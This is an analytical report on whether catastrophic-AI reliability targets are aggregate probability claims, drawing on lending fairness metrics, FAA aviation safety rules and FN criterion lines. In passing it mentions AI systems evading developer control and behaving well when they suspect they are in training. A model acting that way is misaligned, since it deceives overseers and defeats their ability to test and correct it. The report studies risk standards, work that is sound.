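# Are reliability targets for catastrophic AI risk aggregate probability claims?

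## The contrast between average-case and worst-case standards, and the objection to it

Engineers, auditors and regulators hold automated systems to two kinds of standards. An average-case standard sets a requirement for a system's average performance over a stated population of cases. A worst-case standard sets a requirement that must hold for every case in a stated set, however rare. Researchers often associate average-case standards with algorithmic fairness, which studies how models treat different groups of people, and worst-case standards with work on catastrophic AI risk, which aims to stop highly capable systems from causing disasters. Critics think this contrast is overstated. The dispute matters for method because, if both fields are concerned with the same kind of quantity, statistical methods that work in one should also work in the other.

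An auditor typically judges a model that decides who gets a loan by group metrics, which are error rates or other averages computed within a demographic group and compared across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) works through a case built on FICO scores, which are credit scores widely used by American lenders. The classifier is right about 88 percent of the time. Among the people it marks as good risks, 91 percent of the white group and 79 percent of the black group repay. Among those it marks as bad risks, 20 percent of the white group and 13 percent of the black group would have repaid. The overall accuracy doesn't show these differences, which is why auditors split it by group. The group figures are still averages, though, and nobody requires a lender to make no mistakes.

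A developer might require that its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running software or sending messages, never cause a mass-casualty event. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An agent that does a million jobs well and then helps someone release a pathogen on the next one has failed the developer's requirement, even though its average performance is excellent.

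In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that powerful machine-learning systems that fail catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage. He concluded that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution, the range of inputs the system learned from, is not enough. Developers also have to ensure that the system never fails too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability. He was mainly concerned with systems that competently pursue an unintended goal, rather than ones that merely blunder. He considered the difficulty of preventing such failures one of the most likely reasons that alignment might turn out to be impossible with methods like today's.

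*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) restates the contrast for the field as a whole, saying that mainstream evaluation reports average performance while alignment research must "bound the probability and magnitude of worst-case outcomes". But requiring a bound on the probability of an outcome is not obviously the same as requiring that it never happen.

### Four choices inside every standard

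Before anyone can check either kind of standard, someone has to specify which event counts, the population or exposure over which to count it, whether to combine the separate cases by taking an average or a maximum, and what "probability" means in the result.

Which group a lender's model seems to treat unfairly depends partly on which kind of error is measured. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, counted refusals of people who would have repaid. Their criterion, equal opportunity, requires that such people have the same chance of a loan in every group. On a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, a single cutoff for everyone failed this test because Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian ones. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, measured the lender's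 profit. Across 79,251 loans from an online platform, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers took this as a sign that Black borrowers had received relatively favourable terms, and traced it to a model that underestimated their risk. The findings come from different datasets and don't conflict, but an auditor who reported only one of these measures would omit important information.

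People who write about catastrophe have the same freedom. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far above the Californian threshold. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world, and adds in a footnote that a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. So "never" applies only after someone has decided which harms count as catastrophic.

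The population also needs to be defined. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure in which they could occur, measured in units such as flight hours, requests, decisions, deployments or years. For the lending model, the population might be everyone who applied or only those who received loans. The main sample that Coots and colleagues used consists of funded loans, so it excludes applicants the lender rejected.

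The agent's risk can look negligible per request but large per year. Suppose it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a mass-casualty event on any request and handles a million requests a day. Over a year, that is 365 million requests and 0.365 expected events. If the requests fail independently, the chance of at least one event in the year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^365,000,000, or about 31 percent. They will not fail independently if there is a shared fault, a defect present in every copy of the system. The Alignment Research Center similarly points out that, because a system usually spends more time in use than in training, a constant chance of catastrophe can be too small to show up while developers are watching and still large enough to lead to one eventually.

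Then the operator. Write L(x) = 1 if the event occurs in case x, and L(x) = 0 if it does not. An average-case standard limits the mean of L over cases drawn from some distribution D:

E[L(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

where ε is the tolerated rate. A worst-case standard limits the maximum over a set S:

max L(x) = 0, over all x in S,

so that one bad case breaks it.

Suppose a lender's model makes mistakes on 10 percent of a group of 9,000 applicants and on 28 percent of a group of 1,000. It makes 1,180 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, an overall average of 11.8 percent. The maximum over groups is 28 percent, and the maximum over individuals is 100 percent, because some applicants got the wrong answer. With a limit of 15 percent, the model passes on the overall average and fails on the worst group. The worst-group figure combines both operations, since it averages within each group and then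 takes the maximum across groups. The developer's "never" for the agent applies the maximum to single actions, without averaging first.

Finding a maximum does not require probabilities, but it does require a defined set of inputs. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of a program that computes the sine of any number between 0 and 2π with a worst-case error below 10⁻⁸. For larger numbers, the error can grow without limit. For the agent, S might contain only the requests that testers thought of, or every request that anyone could type, and "never" is a far weaker guarantee if it covers only the testers' list. Hostile testing does not by itself produce a worst-case result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that a study can attack a system and still report only its mean performance under attack.

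"Probability" can mean a long-run frequency, which is the share of trials in which an event occurs as the number of trials grows. It can also mean a credence, or degree of belief, which can apply to an event that happens at most once. The lender's error rates are frequencies. Hardt and colleagues point out that with two groups of reasonably balanced size and a yes-or-no outcome, the comparison depends on only eight numbers, which an auditor can estimate very accurately from samples.

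Numbers about AI catastrophe mostly come from judgment rather than records of past outcomes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether that figure assumed the failure would happen. Christiano said it did not; if told that alignment had failed as badly as it could, he would put the loss close to 100 percent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) follows a more structured procedure, using language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate how likely particular doubts are to undermine the argument for a system's safety. Although these estimates varied little, they are still opinions about how likely the doubts are to matter.

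Credence can differ from frequency even in mathematics. The Alignment Research Center imagines a function over N possible inputs. There is a 50 percent chance that it outputs 0 on all of them and a 50 percent chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one, and it is computationally hard to work out which. The true frequency of 1s is either 0 or 1/N, but the reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), which is neither.

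### The objection

The case against the contrast has three premises.

- O1: Catastrophe targets state failure probabilities or expected harm.
- O2: Such numbers describe a population of deployments, not one deployment.
- O3: Fairness has worst-case criteria of its own.

From these the critic concludes that the contrast between averages and worst cases does not separate the two fields.

O1 is a claim about how people write targets down. A reliability target is a stated upper limit on the probability of a given failure per unit of exposure. Expected harm is the sum over outcomes of probability times severity, so a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths contributes as much (0.001 expected deaths) as a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) relies on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide that defines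 risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur, then sets out to estimate its probability on inputs drawn from a distribution D. That probability is the mean of L in the notation above.

Other documents fit O1 less well. Ziosi and colleagues also give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal, which contains no probability. The Californian law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk without a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no quantitative probabilities for specific risks in OpenAI's framework and scored it 0 percent on that criterion. The framework relies on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, rather than on risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood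 of a harm of stated severity. A critic who wants O1 to cover these cases has to argue that they imply a tolerated probability without stating one.

According to O2, a target of at most one failure per million deployments describes a rate across many deployments, since any single deployment either ends in disaster or doesn't. A developer can therefore meet the target and still have a deployment end in catastrophe, much as a lender can meet a limit on its error rate and still wrongly refuse a particular applicant. This premise depends on interpreting the probability as a frequency, but someone who interprets it as a credence can apply it to a single deployment.

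O3 concerns the other side of the contrast. Some fairness researchers use a minimax criterion, which chooses the option whose worst result across a stated set, here the groups, is least bad. Even the group metrics have a worst-case element. Hardt and colleagues also define equalized odds, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and likewise for people who would default. They observe that a classifier meeting this requirement must treat everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". They also discuss an earlier proposal by Cynthia Dwork and co-workers that similar individuals receive similar treatment, a condition on pairs of people that involves no group averages.

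The critic can add that "never" is itself an average-case standard, with ε set to 0, if S is finite and D gives every case in S some weight. The mean of L is then zero exactly when its maximum is zero. On the critic's view, a developer who settles for any ε above 0 has accepted some failures at a stated rate, as the lender does.

### The reply

Defenders of the contrast can grant the wording that O1 points to, and O3 as well. Their quarrel is with the population in O2.

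- R1: A rate needs a stable population of trials.
- R2: An adversary removes the stability.
- R3: An unrepeatable catastrophe removes the trials.

They conclude that rate-based tools are inapplicable in kind to catastrophes of this sort, and not just harder to use.

R1 relies on the idea of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new case. A lender can use last year's applicants because next year's will probably resemble them, and can check a year later whether they did.

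When there is an adversary, that resemblance no longer depends on chance. If one input in a billion makes the agent do something terrible, an ordinary user will almost never enter it, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. The Alignment Research Center notes that users may search for such inputs with more resources than the testers had, and that the AI system itself may behave well when it suspects that it is in training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says that high-reliability engineering, such as nuclear power, largely does not face this adversarial component. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that because "we're being optimized against", developers should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible. It rejects the reassurance that only a small part of an AI's possible actions would be devastating.

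R3 does not depend on an adversary. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to record it. But the premise does not apply equally to every catastrophe, since an incident that injures 51 people, enough to meet the Californian definition, could happen again the next year.

R2 and R3 can also hold separately. Spammers constantly attack email filters, yet operators still see plenty of failures to count. An AI system could cause an unrepeatable disaster through a malfunction, without anyone attacking it. Defenders therefore have to say whether either premise is enough alone or the conclusion needs both.

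### What "in kind" and "in degree" would require

The two standards differ only in degree if a tester with unlimited money and time could determine the number by running enough trials. An event with a probability of one in a billion per request would take around a billion trials to observe even once. That may be infeasible, but the rate exists and every further trial narrows the estimate. A critic who argues that the difference is one of degree has to name the population in which the rate exists and explain why future deployments belong to it.

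The difference is one of kind only if even unlimited trials would fail to settle the number, because there is no fixed quantity to estimate. To establish this from R2, a defender must show that no distribution of test inputs, however broad and however often testers revise it, would yield a rate that stays accurate in use. To establish it from R3, the defender must show that no reference class of lesser events, such as near misses or failures of single components, can substitute for the missing trials. Even if both arguments succeeded, they would rule out only frequencies. Credences, and expected-harm estimates like Christiano's, would still be available unless the defender had a separate argument against assigning probabilities to single events.

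## Failure probability per hour: the aviation target

The best-known numerical target for a catastrophe comes from civil aviation, where engineers try to keep the probability of each catastrophic failure below about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Premises O1 and O2 should hold for this target if they hold for any.

In the United States, the number appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on how manufacturers of large airplanes can satisfy section 25.1309, a safety regulation. The regulation gives no number and requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by failures or errors, such as a loss of control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. This threshold is much lower than the Californian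 law's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that engineers do not expect to occur during the combined operational life of every airplane of the type. It also defines the term numerically, as an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. Less severe conditions have looser limits, on the order of 10⁻⁷ for those that might kill one person and 10⁻⁵ for those that significantly reduce safety margins.

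The average probability per flight hour is itself a fraction:

predicted occurrences over the life of all airplanes of the type ÷ total hours that all those airplanes will fly.

The aviation target is a failure rate per flight hour, so O2 is true of it by definition. But the numerator is a prediction, which complicates matters for the critic. A manufacturer has to calculate it from the failure rates of components before the aircraft type enters service, so the figure is a forecast of a frequency, not a count of past failures.

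### Where one in a billion comes from

A fleet of 100 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷. If its designers will tolerate about one catastrophe from system failures in that time, they have a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 100 failure conditions could each cause a catastrophe and they share the budget equally, each is allowed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

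British regulators reasoned similarly about Concorde. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10 percent of these came from the design of the airplane's systems. They concluded that the combined risk from systems should be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. During certification, they found it onerous and somewhat impractical to check this total by adding up every hazard. They instead assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them. The well-known limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition was therefore derived from a limit for the whole airplane.

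The inputs were rough. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a rate of four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which is four times the British figure. Ten percent of that is four per 10 million hours, and the paper explains the final objective of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement on the record. Both accounts reach 10⁻⁹, but only because Vincent's adds this improvement, and the target was not based on a finding that society tolerates exactly this much risk.

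Over 10⁷ hours, a condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected count of 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01, or about a 1 in 100 chance of occurring. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on the calculation, describes the original intent as a less than 1 in 100 chance that a given system failure causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. An engineer can reasonably say of each condition that she does not expect it to occur.

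She can't say the same of all 100 together. If every condition is at its limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the conditions also occur independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent, even though each condition meets the standard. If they were not independent, the expected number would still be 1, but the 63 percent would change. For a passenger on a two-hour flight, the same 100 conditions add up to a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million.

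The verbal and numerical definitions also become harder to reconcile as fleets grow. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes flown in the same way would accumulate about 10⁸ hours. Each condition at the limit would then have roughly a 10 percent chance of occurring, and the expected number of catastrophes across all 100 conditions would be ten. Each airplane would be as safe as before, and the manufacturer would still meet the hourly number, but "not expected in the life of the fleet" would be harder to defend.

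The choice of fleet is partly administrative. The FAA says it intended such conditions not to occur on any large airplane covered by the rule, whoever built it. But it certifies one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer is responsible only for its own airplanes. Ten types that each met the limit over 10⁷ hours could together have ten expected catastrophes. The limit is also approximate, and a calculated value up to three times as high can count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to support a stricter cutoff.

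These sums describe what the target would permit and are not a forecast for real airliners. A design may have fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions, and many may have probabilities well below the limit. The FAA states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept the values derived for Concorde because experience in service has been acceptable when manufacturers apply those values together with other design rules.

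### What averaging over flights can hide

A limit on the average failure rate does not control how the risk is distributed over time. MathPages compares two systems on an airplane whose flights last ten hours. The first has a constant hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and zero after that. Each has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe on a given flight, so both average 10⁻⁹ per hour.

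If both systems are on an airplane whose flights last two hours, the first still has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second still has a 10⁻⁸ chance of failure per flight, which now averages 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit. Its risk depends on the number of takeoffs, and this airplane makes five times as many takeoffs in the same number of hours.

The FAA deals with this by changing the denominator. If a failure condition arises only in certain phases of flight, manufacturers should divide its probability per flight by one hour rather than by the average flight length. The second system then has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour on both airplanes, ten times the limit. The same hardware can therefore pass or fail depending on the unit of exposure.

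A calculation for the average flight can also miss failures that arise only on other flights. A slow fluid leak, for example, might become critical only on a longer-than-average flight. The FAA asks for a better model of the flight in such cases.

Risk can also be concentrated in a few faulty airplanes. In 1991 a Boeing 767 operated by Lauda Air took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, a device that redirects engine thrust to slow the airplane after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule proposed in December 2022, cites this crash as a reason to limit latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. It distinguishes average risk, the risk on a typical flight across all airplanes of a model, from specific risk, the risk on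 a given flight due to a particular condition such as a latent failure.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a latent failure followed by a second failure. Multiplying the chance that the latent failure is present by the hourly rate of the second gives the average risk. Very different designs can produce the same product:

| Chance that the latent failure is present | Hourly rate of the second failure | Average risk per hour | Under the limits on latent failures |
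|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: latent failure too common |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: too dangerous once it is present |

In the last row, passengers on an affected flight face a risk 100,000 times the average, even though the overall figure meets the target. The rules therefore cap the chance of the latent failure at 1 in 1,000 and the remaining risk, once that failure has occurred, at about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Before relying on these caps, a manufacturer must show that eliminating the two-failure problem, for instance by adding a monitor that detects the first failure, would be impractical.

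The second cap resembles the group metrics used in lending audits. It limits the average risk among flights that carry a particular hidden fault, however low the average risk is across all flights.

### Single failures

Besides the numerical target, Section 25.1309 requires that no catastrophic condition result from a single failure. The FAA tells designers to assume, on any one flight, the failure of any single component or connection, "regardless of its probability". Even if an engineer can show that a valve fails only once in a trillion hours, she still has to design the airplane to survive that failure.

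The rule is a worst-case standard. In the notation used earlier, it requires the maximum of L over S to be 0, where S is the set of single failures and L(x) is 1 if failure x would be catastrophic. The rule predates the numerical target. According to the FAA, regulators judged early airplanes by whether they could survive a single fault, and the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, as designers added more functions whose loss would be catastrophic. It intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgment. The British standard for Concorde originally set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions, because no single failure was supposed to be able to cause one.

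The FAA wrote the rule into section 25.1309 in 1965 and accidentally removed it in 1970, but kept it in guidance and in the regulations for some systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final version of a regulation proposed in 2022, put it back.

The changes included a new requirement on how system failures affect the loads on an airplane's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with including them. The FAA refused to exclude them, partly for consistency with its other rules and partly because it had determined that doing so would reduce safety.

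A critic can reply that the single-failure rule is a means of achieving a low probability. If two channels of a system each have a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during an hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in that hour is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under the limit of one in a billion. Redundancy lets engineers meet that limit with parts that are far less reliable, and whose failure rates they can measure. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion per hour for a single part would take far more hours than any test programme could run.

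However, that calculation assumes the two channels fail independently. If a shared power supply disables both channels once in ten million hours, the true risk is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit, however reliable each channel is on its own. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Without that evidence, the manufacturer can't multiply the probabilities, and the airplane has to survive all the failures happening together.

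Which failures belong in the set S is a matter of judgment. The FAA lets manufacturers ignore a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but they may not use probabilistic methods to make this assessment. There is also some allowance for single failures that become catastrophic only under extremely remote conditions. So even in one of the strictest safety rules in engineering, "regardless of its probability" applies only to the failures left after people have excluded those they find unbelievable.

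### Design errors, evacuations and sabotage

A worn pump can break at any hour, and records of similar pumps show how often this happens. A mistake in a specification, by contrast, is present in every airplane of the type from delivery and takes effect whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. The FAA defines mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as errors, which it says may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

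Engineers can find such errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing. This may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all their possible states, or impractical because there would be too many tests. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that errors have been found and fixed. The work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. Software for a critical flight control system therefore faces stricter procedures than software for a minor function, and confidence in it depends on how people built and checked it.

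Other hazards also lack usable probabilities. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of mistakes by pilots or maintenance workers, so specialists judge whether people can reasonably be expected to carry out the actions a design relies on. It exempts escape equipment from the probability requirement because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of the various scenarios. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

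Estimating probabilities is easier when records exist, as they do for much of the weather. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for many conditions, so a manufacturer can use one in 100,000 per flight hour for the strongest gusts and turbulence that the design must withstand. Even these figures can be uncertain. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the circular lists both one in 100 flights, from observation in service, and four in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which differ by a factor of 2,500. Where there is no accepted figure, as for air colder than −70 °C, a manufacturer must assume that the condition occurs unless it can justify a probability below 1.

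Sabotage gets no probability of either sort. The FAA defines an external event as one that originates outside the airplane, such as lightning, ice or a bird strike, and excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". A manufacturer can therefore meet the 10⁻⁹ target without estimating the chance that someone plants a bomb. Separate industry standards cover airworthiness security, and the circular lists them among its related documents. The definition includes no reason for the exclusion. Regulators may have thought that sabotage has no stable rate, or may have left security to other specialists.

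### What the case gives each side

The critic is right about the target itself. Regulators began with something close to "this must not happen", translated it into a failure rate over a fleet, and accepted that an airplane could meet the rate and still crash. They did this for events that kill hundreds of people, so the contrast can't be defended on the ground that catastrophes are too serious for average failure rates.

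The critic's argument is weaker when it treats the rate as the whole standard. The FAA says that a quantitative analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too variable and uncertain. A low calculated probability is not enough if relevant experience shows that the failure can happen. A manufacturer has to meet both the average-case limit and the worst-case rule for the same conditions.

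This reasoning is more compatible with caring only about probabilities than defenders of the contrast might like. The stated worry is that the estimate may be wrong, and someone who cares only about probabilities but doesn't fully trust her own could sensibly adopt a rule against single failures as a precaution. The worry gives no reason to deny that a true rate exists. Trust in the estimates is also hard to establish after certification. Vincent observes that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid over an aircraft type's whole operational life, although investigators may revisit them after an accident.

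Defenders find more support in the hazards the number does not cover. For evacuations, human error and design mistakes, regulators used requirements of a different form rather than a very cautious rate. That fits R1, the premise that a rate needs a stable population of trials. The exclusion of sabotage fits R2, but because it is unexplained, it is weak evidence for a claim about what probability can and cannot do. The case does not support R3, since airliners have crashed many times and investigators have learned from the wreckage.

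How far the aviation precedent applies to AI depends on which aviation hazard an AI failure most resembles. If an agent gives dangerous help in response to a particular request, the cause is a behaviour present in every copy of the model since its release, rather than a worn-out part, and the person who triggers it may have sought it out. Aviation regulators would treat the flaw as a design error, to be handled through development assurance, and the deliberate attack as a security matter. A developer who promises fewer than one catastrophe per billion requests is therefore applying the number to hazards that those regulators handle by other means.

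## Expected harm and risk thresholds for AI

The aviation limit is the same for a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill 300. Regulators in many other industries set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, and researchers who propose limits for AI want them to cover both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives expected harm. Premise O1 holds that catastrophe targets state either failure probabilities or expected harm. Testing this premise outside aviation requires working out what expected harm omits, then checking what AI laws and developers' documents contain.

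Suppose that each year system A has a probability of 0.1 of an accident that kills one person, and system B has a probability of 0.0001 of an accident that kills 1,000:

A: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

B: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

Over a century, A will kill about ten people, one at a time. B will probably kill nobody, but it has about a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people at once. A mistaken estimate could also be noticed sooner for A, because its operator has a 65 percent chance of seeing an accident within ten years. B's operator could go a whole career without seeing one and still not know whether the estimate of 0.0001 per year was right.

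Expected harm also doesn't account for who is at risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions that American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. So some standards for industrial disasters already treat groups separately, as lending audits do.

### Limits that tighten as accidents get larger

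Regulators who want to distinguish A from B can plot an FN-curve for each system. F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. For A, F(1) is 0.1 and F(n) is 0 for any larger n. For B, F(n) is 0.0001 for every n from 1 to 1,000 and 0 beyond that. The values of F(n) add up to the expected number of deaths a year, because an accident that kills k people counts once in each of F(1) through F(k). Regulators can therefore calculate expected harm from the curve, but they can't reconstruct the curve from expected harm alone.

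The regulator then chooses a criterion line, C(n), which gives the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with n or more deaths. A system meets the criterion if

max F(n)/C(n) ≤ 1, over all n ≥ 1.

If the regulator sets C(n) = 0.1/n, A and B are both exactly at the limit, since F(1) and C(1) are both 0.1, and F(1,000) and C(1,000) are both 0.0001. If the regulator chooses C(n) = 0.1/n² instead, A is still at the limit, but C(1,000) falls to 10⁻⁷ and B exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. To comply, B's operator would have to reduce the chance of the accident to one in ten million a year. B would then cause 0.0001 expected deaths a year, a thousandth of A's figure.

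On logarithmic scales these lines are straight, with slopes of −1 and −2, and engineers often treat a steeper line as showing greater aversion to large accidents. The risk consultant Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that even the shallower line doesn't hold expected deaths constant once a system can have accidents of many sizes. A third system whose curve follows the line 0.1/n at every n up to 1,000 would have 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) expected deaths, or about 0.75 a year. That is 7.5 times the figure for A or B, although all three systems are exactly at the limit.

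| | System A | System B | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Highest F(n)/C(n) when C(n) = 0.1/n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F(n)/C(n) when C(n) = 0.1/n² | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A criterion line combines the two operators from the start of this report. Each F(n) is a rate over many years, as in an average-case standard, but the regulator then takes a maximum across accident sizes. A lender's worst-group error rate has the same structure, with groups of applicants in place of accident sizes. A system that meets the line can still kill 1,000 people. The critic can count criterion lines in favour of O1 because they are limits on frequencies, though not on expected harm.

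### The objection that criterion lines are inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They preferred to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. Disutility measures how bad an outcome is and need not be proportional to the number of deaths.

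*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems. One has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both are exactly at the limit if C(n) = 1/n. If the regulator assesses them together as one system, the allowance should be 2/n, because each would have had 1/n separately. The combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11, against an allowance of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. For at least 100 deaths, the ratio is 0.5. The combined system therefore seems to be well within the limit, although neither part has become safer.

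This happens because each system uses its full allowance at only one size of accident, so combining them lets one use the other's spare allowance. If the regulator kept the line at 1/n for the combined system, the ratio would be 1.1 and the combined system would fail, which is no more consistent. A limit on expected deaths avoids the problem, since each system causes one expected death a year and together they cause two.

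A company could exploit the inconsistency. If accidents at both plants became 80 percent more frequent, each plant would fail on its own, with a ratio of 1.8. But if the company registered them as a single site with a doubled allowance, they would pass with a ratio of 0.99.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, found a related problem: acceptance limits in general can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a major accident, and a company builds the cheapest design that passes. The cheap design has a chance of 1.5 in 10,000 and the expensive one 0.5 in 10,000, so the company chooses the expensive one. Now suppose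 a coin toss will decide whether anyone builds the plant at all. This halves both probabilities, so both designs pass and the company switches to the cheap one, even though the coin toss has no bearing on which design is better.

The best answer to Evans and Verlander is to accept their arithmetic but use the line only as an outer limit, not to choose between designs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similar approach to industrial risk in general. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* refers to three regions of risk, including an unacceptable one. Companies outside the unacceptable region must still reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also from HSE, companies compare the net cost of a safety measure with its benefits, such as lives saved, and may reject the measure only if the cost is grossly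 disproportionate. Once a company is within the outer limit, calculations of average harm can therefore guide most decisions.

Evans and Verlander could reply that a cap on expected disutility would make a better outer limit, because it adds up correctly. But a cap on an average lets an operator trade one kind of accident for another. For example, a plant might have a single-death accident about once in ten years and a 0.0001 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000, for a total of about 0.2 expected deaths a year. If 0.2 were the only limit, the operator could eliminate the small accidents and let the chance of the large one double. The line 0.1/n would forbid this, because the large accident would then be twice as likely as the line allows. A regulator might well want to forbid it too, since they can confirm from records that small accidents have fallen but can only estimate the chance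 of the large one.

The inconsistency results from refusing that trade. It is probably tolerable if the regulator decides in advance what counts as one system, as the FAA does when it certifies one airplane type at a time, but harder to accept if companies can decide this themselves.

Defenders of average harm can treat B as worse than A. Høj shows that a line with slope −α corresponds to a disutility of n^α for an accident with n deaths. Someone who finds 1,000 deaths at once more than 1,000 times as bad as one death can therefore include that judgment in the average. But the weights quickly become extreme. Starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a single death, a slope of −2 implies a loss of 7 trillion francs for an accident that kills 1,000. A slope of −3 implies 7,000 trillion, more than 70 times the world's yearly income. Høj recommends estimating and including the indirect consequences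 of large accidents instead of choosing a slope. This seems right where people can estimate such consequences, but it requires another forecast about events that have rarely or never happened.

### When a tiny probability dominates

Neither method handles extremely unlikely and extremely severe outcomes well. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If you think the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and the war would kill five billion people, keeping your wallet results in five expected deaths. To minimise expected deaths, you should hand it over, even though the stranger has offered no evidence. A criterion line of 0.1/n would not help, since it allows five billion deaths a probability of only 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is less than one in a billion.

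Smith considers a rule that ignores any outcome below a chosen probability as "de minimis", or too small to count. With a cutoff of 0.001 a year, A still causes 0.1 expected deaths, but B's accident is ignored. The two systems are therefore equally bad on expected deaths, but B is far worse on the steeper criterion line and A is worse under the cutoff.

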